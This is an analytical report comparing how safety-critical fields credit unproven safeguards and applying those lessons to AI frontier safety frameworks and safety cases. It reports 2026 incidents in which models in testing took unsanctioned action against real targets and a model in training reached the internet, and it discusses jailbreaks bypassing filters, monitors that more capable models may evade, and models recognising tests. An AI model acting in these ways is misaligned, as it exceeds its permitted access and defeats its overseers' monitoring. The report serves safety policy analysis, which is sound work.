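The Waymo data support an important premise of the RAND model, that automated cars can become much safer than human drivers, but they do not test the model's main conclusion. Kalra and Groves compared early deployment with waiting. The cars in the Waymo study appear to be well past the 10% mark, and their record is closer to the standard that a cautious regulator would have waited for. Testing the conclusion would require data on what happens when millions of people use cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, and on how much faster those cars improve as a result.

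The outcome differs too. RAND's model predicts deaths, but deaths are rare even on the road. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about 0.7 would be expected over 56.7 million miles at that rate. A fleet no safer than the average driver would have about an even chance of completing the distance without a death. It would need about 250 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 1.2. (City streets have a different rate from the national average, so these figures are only a guide.)

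The change that RAND modelled would also involve far more driving than Waymo's 56.7 million miles. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, which is more than 50,000 times as far. To save hundreds of thousands of lives, automated cars would have to replace a large share of human driving, in places and weather that Waymo had not yet tried.

How many crashes a lower crash rate per mile prevents also depends on what passengers would otherwise have done. A trip reduces risk if the passenger would have driven or taken a taxi, but adds a small risk if they would have taken a train or stayed at home. The miles a car drives empty between passengers also add a small risk. What would have happened anyway also determines *u* in the break-even condition.

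Eight years after the projection, measurements support one of its premises, but its conclusion is still largely untested, even though the field has unusually good data.

### Why crashes can be counted and catastrophes cannot

Injury crashes are common enough for chance variation to average out. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 200 injury crashes over a distance in which automated cars had 40. The 95% confidence interval for the automated cars' underlying average is about 29 to 54 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 73% and 86%. That is precise enough for most decisions.

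In the running example, the developer will almost certainly see no catastrophe in the first year, whether or not its safeguards work. If it initially put a 10% probability on its safeguards not working at all, a year without a catastrophe would lower that probability only to about 9.99%. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the risk is below 5 in 100,000 a year, it would need about 60,000 years of deployment without a catastrophe.

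Several developers could pool their experience, but frontier models and their safeguards change within months, so a record from one model may not apply to the next. Car software also changes, but roads and pedestrians change slowly, and cars can accumulate millions of miles between major updates.

Developers can count events that are more frequent than catastrophes, such as successful jailbreaks, missed alerts and traffic that bypasses a filter, just as car safety researchers count injury crashes when deaths are too rare. This substitution has limits even for cars, because a system that prevents 85% of serious injuries might prevent a larger or smaller share of deaths. It is much less reliable for AI, because nobody has a record of past catastrophes to show how many missed alerts correspond to one.

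### Failure rates and disclosed failures

The incidents of 2026 show that particular assumptions were false, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove an assumption. The number of incidents doesn't establish that safeguards often fail, because a failure rate also requires the number of times a safeguard could have failed, which the disclosures seldom provide.

Anthropic's review of its evaluations seems to be an exception, since three incidents in 141,006 runs would be about 1 in 47,000. But in a follow-up letter, US congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents (Casar's office, 2026). If only 1,000 of the runs had both a suitable target and an open connection, the relevant rate would be 3 in 1,000. The numerator is also uncertain.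 The Hugging Face attack could count as one failure of isolation or as 700 misbehaving agents.

According to rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July, using several models that were deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real targets. Because the total number of runs was reported, a rate can be calculated. It is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. The rate applies to that challenge and that mix of models, and testers had removed some of the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same.

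Disclosures also depend on what developers notice and are willing to publish. A developer with poor monitoring may find nothing to disclose and so look better than one that searches 141,006 runs and reports the results. Anthropic says it published its failures partly to encourage others to look for the same gaps, and The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its safeguards. The other companies could have no such gaps, could have not looked for them, or could have looked without publishing the results.

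Even Anthropic's list is incomplete. The company had Claude review a draft of the August report with access to internal records, and Claude objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident it judged to be among the most informative about the models' alignment. Thezvi considers the report modestly good news if the disclosed failures are most of the serious ones, and bad news if they are a small sample. The report doesn't show which is true. A developer could help by publishing how many routes into its models it checked for missing classifiers and how many lacked them.

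## When do other safety-critical fields give credit for unproven protection?

AI developers can rarely calculate how often their safeguards fail, so a safety case has to credit those safeguards on weaker evidence or not at all. Engineers and regulators in older fields have faced the same choice. A chemical company has to decide how much credit to give an alarm before it has prevented an explosion. Drug regulators have to decide whether to approve a cancer drug before its final trial is finished, because a patient with advanced cancer may not live that long.

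### Process safety

Chemical and oil companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough protection against a particular accident. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) describes it as a simplified risk assessment that checks whether the independent layers of protection meet the organisation's risk criteria. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, such as a controller failing, and then reduces that frequency by a fixed factor for each safeguard that qualifies. The analyst gives no credit for other safeguards, even if staff believe they are useful.

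To qualify, a safeguard has to be:

- specific, meaning that it detects or prevents the accident in question;
- independent of the failure that starts the accident and of the other safeguards that earn credit;
- dependable enough to justify the credit;
- auditable, so that staff can inspect it, test it and keep records.

The consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard may qualify for one accident but not for another at the same plant, and that people often get this wrong. The rules exist largely to restrain analysts. Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* explains that fixed criteria make the process less subjective and its decisions easier to defend. Without them, a team under pressure could keep counting alarms and procedures until the plant looked safe.

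GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs* gives the example of a high-pressure separator. If the liquid level in this vessel drops too far, pressure can escape and burst equipment downstream. A controller normally prevents this by closing a valve. A low-level alarm counts as a separate layer of protection because it has its own connections and hardware, staff can inspect it, it works at least 90% of the time, and it measures the liquid level directly.

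To put invented numbers on this, suppose the controller fails once every ten years, the alarm and the operator who answers it fail one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The frequency of a burst is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 a year.

If the company's limit is 1 in 10,000, the plant only just meets it. But if the alarm used the controller's sensor, one faulty sensor would disable both. The alarm would then earn no credit, the estimate would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the company would have to add more protection. Such an alarm would still help when the controller failed for some other reason. LOPA gives no credit for this partial help, which makes the method crude but hard to manipulate.

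#### Caps on credit

The international standard for this work, IEC 61511, also limits the credit given to the ordinary control system that runs a plant from day to day. According to the consultancy Kenexis, a company can assume that this system reduces the estimated risk by a factor of at most 10, and can count no more than two credits for it in any one scenario. Kenexis adds that a backup controller on hot standby does not count as redundancy. Staff adjust and override ordinary controls all the time, so a company that wants more credit has to build a separate safety system to a stricter standard and keep testing it.

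Analysts conventionally apply the same factor of 10 to a person who responds to an alarm, if the alarm is clear and the person has written instructions and enough time to act.

Some accidents show why these rules set conditions. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London, and the vapour exploded and injured 43 people. British investigators found that the tank's level gauge had stuck, which also silenced the alarms that relied on its reading. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it could not work because staff had not fitted the padlock that held it in position. The depot had fewer layers of protection than it seemed to, because the gauge and its alarms were really one layer. A proper inspection would have found that the switch was not working.

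### Nuclear power

American reactor operators can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change their licences, for instance to keep a pump out of service for longer during repairs. Some of these changes increase risk slightly. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* sets limits on how much they can raise the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | NRC's usual response |
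|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the request without requiring a figure for the reactor's total risk |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The operator must also meet limits ten times stricter for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early. The NRC calls the limits approximate and examines a request more closely the nearer it comes to a limit.

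These rules limit both marginal and absolute risk, whereas people debating Anthropic's policy treat the two as alternatives. The baseline also differs, because the NRC compares a reactor with the same reactor before the change. An operator therefore can't argue that its request adds little risk because other reactors are dangerous too.

The NRC requires an operator that proposes to increase risk to describe the benefits, which should be in proportion to the increase. In the earlier notation, Anthropic's approach allows a risk *r* up to *L* + *b*, where *L* is the usual limit and *b* is the value of the benefit. The NRC generally keeps *r* below *L*, so a benefit can justify an increase within the limit but does not raise the limit.

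The NRC also restricts trades between risks. An operator can combine changes that increase risk with others that reduce it, but it has to quantify each one. It cannot offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. This is probably because estimates for rare events are much less certain, so an operator could otherwise offset a real increase with a doubtful reduction. The NRC also expects operators to track cumulative changes, since ten increases of 0.9 in a million add up to 9 in a million.

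As well as meeting the numerical limits, the operator has to preserve defence in depth (successive layers of protection), because some ways of failing are unknown and therefore missing from every calculation. This requirement addresses the same problem as the argument-failure formula, but without anyone having to estimate the chance that the argument is wrong. The NRC prefers built-in equipment to measures that depend on training, inspection or procedures, and an operator that relies on such measures has to show that it does not rely on them too heavily.

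#### Portable emergency equipment

In 2011 a tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The following year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and the industry responded with a programme called FLEX, based largely on portable pumps and generators. Many operators then wanted credit for this equipment in their risk calculations for other kinds of accident. A lower calculated risk could, for example, justify more time for repairs.

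The industry proposed a simple way to calculate the credit. It assumed a 10% chance that staff would fail to deploy the equipment and, where a plant kept a spare set, a 1% chance that the equipment itself would fail. NRC staff replied in *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015) that the 10% figure was "not supported by any analyses or data".

The NRC staff also objected that the industry had treated bad weather as a random event, unlikely to coincide with the need for the equipment. A hurricane that cuts off a plant's power also makes it harder to drive a pump across the site, so bad conditions are most likely when the plant needs the equipment. The industry had proposed doubling the failure probability in adverse conditions, but the staff pointed out that such conditions might make the task impossible. The calculation also seemed to leave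 out common-cause failure of the machines, and its single figure for human error could hide several separate actions that depend on each other.

The staff thought a rough but arguably conservative value might be enough for narrow decisions, such as judging how serious an inspection finding was. For a lasting change to a plant's licence, they wanted a proper analysis of human reliability and data from tests of the actual equipment. In comments on another industry document, NRC staff asked the industry to make clear that qualitative insights could not replace quantitative inputs.

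Better evidence took years to arrive. At a public meeting in November 2017, Presley still described industry data on failure rates as extremely limited (*Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA*). The NRC's existing methods for estimating human error mostly assumed that work of this kind was not feasible, and so gave it no credit.

The NRC then asked six experts, three from its own staff and three from industry, to estimate how often people would fail. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline and colleagues, 2020) reports that the experts put the average chance of failing to carry out the whole strategy at 51%. Much of this came from the decision to declare a long-term loss of power, rather than from moving heavy machinery. The experts gave staff a 31% chance of failing to declare it in one scenario and 19% in another. Declaring it commits the plant to disconnecting some power supplies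 and reassigning people, so staff might hold back in the hope of restoring normal power.

The estimates apply only to the scenarios studied, which were deliberately difficult. Experts' figures for the same action differed by up to a factor of ten, and Xing and colleagues did not record each expert's full uncertainty distribution, which they call a "fundamental flaw". A follow-up study with plant visits found that operators had become more reliable by 2019 as the industry improved its FLEX programmes.

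*FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, by Linthicum and Powell, covers 794 events at 99 plants up to about 2019. Portable diesel generators failed to start about 4% of the time, and their hourly failure rate implied about a 22% chance that a generator would stop during a 24-hour run.

| Input | Industry's figure in 2015 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff fail to deploy the equipment | 10% | 51%, judged by experts for demanding scenarios |
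| Equipment fails, with a spare available | 1% | About 6% over 24 hours, if two diesel generators fail independently |

The 6% follows from a 25% chance that one generator fails to start or to keep running. With the industry's figures, the strategy would fail about 11% of the time and cut the relevant risk to a ninth. With the later figures, it would fail about 54% of the time and cut that risk by less than half.

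The machine data may be too pessimistic, because plants rarely run this equipment for more than an hour. Linthicum and Powell attribute the high rates to a small number of failures over very few running hours, and some of those failures were early faults that plants may since have fixed. But with so little running time, the industry had little basis for its optimistic figure either.

The standard failure rates appeared in February 2022 in *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022), almost ten years after the NRC's order. Plants kept the equipment throughout that time. Xing and colleagues' experts thought the equipment made plants safer whether or not it lowered the calculated risk. A regulator can therefore require a safeguard long before letting anyone use it to justify more risk elsewhere.

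### Medicine

In the United States, the FDA normally approves a drug after trials show that it helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. For this approval, a company can rely on a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company has to run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail.

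The FDA introduced this route largely in response to AIDS, when patients were dying before trials could finish and waiting for certainty meant more deaths. The patients who took the risk of an unproven drug were also the ones who stood to benefit, and they could refuse it.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (JAMA, 2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals for more than five years. The approvals were granted from 2013 to 2017, and each covered one drug for one use.

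| Outcome | Number of approvals, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 7 (15%) |
| Shown to improve survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials | 20 (43%) |

At least nine of the 29 conversions therefore happened without proof that patients lived longer or better. The FDA often accepted evidence that a drug delayed the growth of the cancer, which is also a surrogate. Some of the drugs with no demonstrated benefit may well work, since a trial that doesn't show a benefit doesn't always rule one out. But the companies had received credit for a benefit to patients, and after more than five years nobody had demonstrated that benefit for most of these approvals.

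If an AI developer's projected benefits came true 43% of the time, a projected benefit would have to be about 2.3 times as large as the added risk to offset it on average. Drug companies had trial data on the surrogate before they made their projections, but a developer that expects its safety research to lower the risk from other companies' models usually has no evidence as direct.

Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Liu and colleagues found that the typical time to withdrawal for cancer drugs had fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years.

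Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Starting early matters because patients have little reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo once their doctors can prescribe the drug. The FDA must set conditions for the trial by the time of approval, including a target completion date, and the company must report progress about every six months. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

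### Aviation

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and MCAS relied on only one such sensor at a time.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it should not, pilots would recognise the problem, counter it immediately with the ordinary controls, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. On that basis it classified the failure as "major" in normal flight. Under certification guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. If the failure would be catastrophic without a correct pilot response, the assumption raised the permitted failure rate by a factor of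 up to 10,000.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in September 2019. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but had not simulated the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the same fault also shook the control column to warn of a stall and produced conflicting readings of speed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong while responding to several alarms at once.

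As with FLEX and hurricanes, the sensor fault that started the accident also made the human response harder. LOPA's independence condition would therefore have been difficult to satisfy. Boeing had relied on pilots responding within about four seconds, but a congressional investigation later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

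The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts pilots might face at once, and to require the same for other airliners whose safety assessments assumed pilots would respond promptly. It also asked the FAA to work with experts in human performance to develop sound methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and to write those methods into its rules. The remaining recommendations included tools to help pilots diagnose a failure.

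Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event, with too little force to overpower the pilot. Pilots also received new training, but the redesign made safety depend much less on how they reacted.

The three engineering fields gave very different amounts of credit for human action:

| Human response | Factor by which it lowered the estimated or permitted risk |
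|---|---|
| A plant operator answers a clear alarm | At most 10 |
| Nuclear staff deploy portable equipment in a demanding scenario | About 2, on the experts' estimate |
| Pilots counter an unwanted MCAS activation | Up to 10,000, implied by the hazard category |

The largest credit had no explicit figure. Boeing never had to defend a claim that pilots would fail only once in 10,000 times, because that assumption was part of a category.

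### Applying the rules to AI

A cap is the easiest rule to transfer, because it requires no data about the safeguard. But a cap on each safeguard would change nothing in the running example, where the developer claims exactly a factor of 10 each for its filter and its monitor. The developer could also add a third safeguard and claim a factor of 1,000. A cap on the combined credit would be more effective. If safeguards that nobody had observed in use could together earn no more than a factor of 10, the residual risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year, twice the developer's limit of 5 in 100,000. The developer would then have to start with a less dangerous model or gather better evidence.

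Any number chosen for the cap would be fairly arbitrary. Process engineers have decades of experience with valves and alarms, which generally don't face adversaries searching for weaknesses. A filter that fails one time in ten this month might fail almost every time after somebody publishes a jailbreak. A cap also gives a strong safeguard no more credit than a mediocre one, which weakens the incentive to improve safeguards. Process safety partly solves this by allowing more credit for systems that meet a stricter standard, and AI rules could do the same for safeguards with a good record against real attacks.

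AI safeguards also need to be independent, but inspectors cannot confirm this by checking that they are physically separate. Two monitors may run on different computers and still share a blind spot because their developers trained them on similar data. A workable default would be to count the filter and the monitor as a single safeguard until joint tests show that they fail independently.

The cases of FLEX and the 737 MAX suggest that AI developers should also check whether a monitor becomes more likely to fail as the need for it grows. A more capable model can do more harm if it misbehaves, and may also be better at hiding its conduct from the monitor. Tests on weaker models would miss this, much as Boeing's simulator test left out the extra alarms.

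#### Deadlines and withdrawal

Deadlines need the most adjustment. Confirmatory cancer trials can take several years, and the FLEX data took almost ten, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. A developer could promise a study that finishes after the model is retired. The deadline has to fall well within the model's working life, and the study has to measure events that happen often, such as successful jailbreaks.

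A short deadline also limits the damage from a wrong projection, because the developer has to withdraw the model sooner if the evidence does not arrive. But a developer that released a new model every three months, each with new provisional credit and the same doubts, would face as much risk over a year as one that kept a single model in service. Preventing this would require tracking cumulative changes, as the NRC does.

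AI systems are updated often, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The NRC expects an analysis to match the plant as it is built and operated, and an FDA approval covers a particular drug for a particular use. Repeating every test after every small update to an AI system would be impractical, so the developer could decide beforehand which changes cancel the credit, such as access to new tools or a large gain in capability.

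A developer can switch off a model on its own servers far faster than a drugmaker can recall a drug. The developer can't recall model files it has published, so a safety case for an open release should earn no credit for withdrawal. Even with a hosted model, someone has to decide to switch it off. The FLEX experts saw a substantial chance that trained staff would hesitate to declare an emergency, and Makena's maker fought the drug's withdrawal after its confirmatory trial failed. If credit expired unless the developer produced the evidence, nobody would have to revoke it.

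All these rules work better when the company seeking credit does not also grant it. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. The NRC allows operators to approve some changes themselves, but gives them less flexibility than it has in its own decisions. If a change exceeds a limit, the operator cannot approve it by arguing that the limit is approximate, and has to send the case to the NRC. Most AI developers still approve their own safety cases, and for many of their decisions there is no outside body that could review a case that exceeds a limit.

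## What do AI frameworks and rules require before a mitigation counts?

Most AI developers approve their own safety cases, so the evidence they need before taking credit for a mitigation depends largely on how they word their own policies. Those policies now have some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. These fines also give developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate.

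A policy can require a measured effect, a stated level of confidence, a safety margin, independent review, or a stop if the mitigation fails. The main policies require some of these but not others.

### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches the higher Critical threshold, the same requirement applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

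OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report that describes its safeguards and how it verified that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The test therefore requires evidence that the safeguards work, but it sets no number for "sufficiently". Two reviewers could both apply the test correctly and still disagree about whether the running example's projected risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is low enough, or whether 90% confidence in that figure is enough.

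OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Like Anthropic's provisions on marginal risk, this could let a model pass with weaker safeguards than it would have needed before the other developer's release.

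OpenAI first applied the Critical designation on 1 September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it judged that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated from 2023, and that OpenAI had paused many research workloads related to Astra or cybersecurity until they met a tougher standard. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, set no end date for the pause. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that staff would be unable to proceed for as long as it took to meet the requirements.

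Monitoring under the tougher standard adds computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Overhead that large gives teams a standing reason to run a safeguard on less of their traffic, so the evidence for it has to include where it runs as well as how well it detects problems.

#### The governance framework of May 2026

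OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its obligations in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

OpenAI writes that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a residual risk. For example, it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. It also treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later elicit more capability from the same model. Both practices guard against underestimating what a model can do, but not against overestimating how well a safeguard works. In the running example, they might raise the estimated unmitigated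 risk above 1 in 1,000, but they would not change the two 90% figures.

More usefully, OpenAI must write down why it considers the risk acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For the running example's filter, these might include someone publishing a jailbreak that works on every request, or customers connecting the model to new tools. Listing these conditions identifies the defeaters in advance. The list becomes a stopping rule only if the developer also decides who will watch for each condition and what will happen when one occurs.

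OpenAI takes a different approach to harmful manipulation, such as using a model to influence an election. It calls this approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after deployment may address these risks better than testing beforehand. For these risks, it therefore relies mainly on a mitigation that it can measure only once the model is in use.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls Anthropic would need at each capability level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now specifies what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument must cover. For a model that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, the recommended "strong argument" would probably include a strong case that the safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". For AI that can automate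 research, the argument should meet "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems might have produced much of the evidence and could have manipulated it.

This standard can cover safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but it does not define "strong". Anthropic comes closer to a measurable requirement in its plans for itself, where it promises classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers. Testers could check this by attacking both versions with the same effort. But matching the original would not show that the new version is good enough, because attackers improve and an equally robust filter may stop a smaller share of attempts two years later.

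Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer for capability testing. Anthropic removed it because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine precisely how large the buffer should be, and asked instead for informal estimates of how much further development would improve a model. Anthropic was honest about this uncertainty, but uncertainty about the right size for a buffer is usually a reason to choose a generous one.

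#### Mitigations that are not yet in place

A risk report can describe mitigations Anthropic has in place or plans "to implement shortly". Anthropic must then either keep its practices consistent with the description or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later risk report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

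This rule makes silent backsliding harder, but it leaves open whether a planned mitigation may lower the risk rating before it exists. Suppose the developer in the running example has deployed its filter and expects to finish its monitor within a month. Without the monitor, the projected risk is 10 in 100,000 a year, ten times the figure with both safeguards. If the safety case already counts the monitor, but the monitor takes five months to finish, readers could rely on the lower figure until the next report. The developer could avoid this by publishing both figures and basing its decision on the higher one until the monitor is running.

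#### The timing of external review

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The reviewers get the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. The external review can correct the public record and influence later decisions, but may come too late to affect the current one. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the Board and the Trust review the report.

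### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company develops safeguards, tests their robustness and writes a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse. The case covers factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before the model's general release. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

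Including the likelihood of misuse is reasonable, since a weak filter matters less if hardly anyone will attack it. But it lets one projection make up for another. A developer that can't show its filter is strong could argue that attackers are rare, and the number of attackers is usually harder to measure than the filter's strength.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in its final version of July 2025, addresses doubtful mitigations most directly. A developer that signs its safety chapter has to define measurable tiers of risk, explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and apply a safety margin. The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessment and the effectiveness of the mitigations, so it has to account for the possibility that somebody gets around a safeguard or switches it off. If the risk is not acceptable,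 the developer has to take steps such as adding mitigations, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

The Code does not set the size of the margin, and a margin that looks large can be too small. In the running example, the limit of 5 in 100,000 is five times the projected risk of 1 in 100,000. But at 90% confidence in the safeguards, the total risk could be 10.9 in 100,000, more than twice the limit, because the risk could be a hundred times the projection if the projection is wrong. To choose a sensible margin, a developer must first judge how likely its projection is to be wrong.

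### How the requirements compare

| Policy | Measured effect | Confidence level | Safety margin | Independent review | Stop if the mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two frameworks | Evidence of effectiveness, with no set figure | Not set | "Appropriate", with no set size | An internal group reviews; outside experts contribute where appropriate | No deployment while the residual risk is above the acceptable level |
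| Anthropic's policy | A discussion of effectiveness; classifiers no weaker than its first ones | Not set | Not set | In limited circumstances | Report the change; delay in limited circumstances |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Tests of robustness | Not set | Early warnings before a critical capability level | An internal body decides | May put deployment or development on hold |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers and evaluations | Not set | Required, including for uncertain mitigations, with no set size | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Add mitigations, restrict access or withdraw |

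The confidence column is empty, even though confidence affects the result in the running example more than a third safeguard would. Without a confidence requirement, a developer can meet the other requirements with a projection it is unsure about.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries and found similar gaps. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider", which left them free to decide later whether to pause.

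Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each risk threshold with a threshold for how effective safeguards must be. If a model reaches the first and its safeguards fall short of the second, the developer should pause. Developers should use risk modelling to justify the required effectiveness, and should include a margin in the thresholds. This would settle in advance what "sufficiently minimized" means for each risk threshold.

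The scores measure only whether a commitment appears on paper, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. Some of the same researchers had also proposed the framework used as the benchmark, so a low score partly measures distance from their own approach. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which gives some support to the claim that companies could do better.

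The frameworks have since diverged. OpenAI has published risk tiers for its legal obligations and promised to record the conditions that would undermine each justification, which makes its decisions somewhat easier to check. Anthropic now publishes its reasoning about residual risk, so outsiders can see more of how it reached a decision. But the February 2026 rewrite of its framework replaced lists of future controls with the "strong argument" standard, which makes its next decision harder to predict.

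### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The policies above deal mainly with release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test. On 28 September 2026, eight days after a model in training reached the internet, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documentation it wants to require before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

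The guidelines cover training a model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. They recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and setting thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

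The procedure for approving a run is more demanding than anything in OpenAI's published frameworks. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, it works as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent report.
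4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI also prepares to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

The dissent report resembles the counter-cases that outside reviewers wrote about DeepMind's safety case, and it makes finding problems someone's job. Because of the veto, a run needs every reviewer's agreement. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case, but the guidelines as reported do not give them a veto. The guidelines also specify a procedure but not an acceptable level of risk. They call for monitoring with high recall, meaning that it catches most of the misbehaviour it targets, but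 give no figure for how high recall must be.

OpenAI described the guidelines as a work in progress. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts whether they would be enough, but thinks they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

#### Review at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described a process with three stages: research in sealed environments, practical use by its own employees, and release to outside users. A model needs a safety review to move between stages. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, which is better than assessing each safeguard separately. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

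The safety case changes as a model moves from training to practical use. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet rely on the model to behave well. Once employees use the model for practical work, it needs access to more systems, and the safety case has to rely more on its good behaviour. The sandbox no longer counts as a mitigation when the model works outside it, and evidence that training has made a model behave well is among the hardest to obtain.

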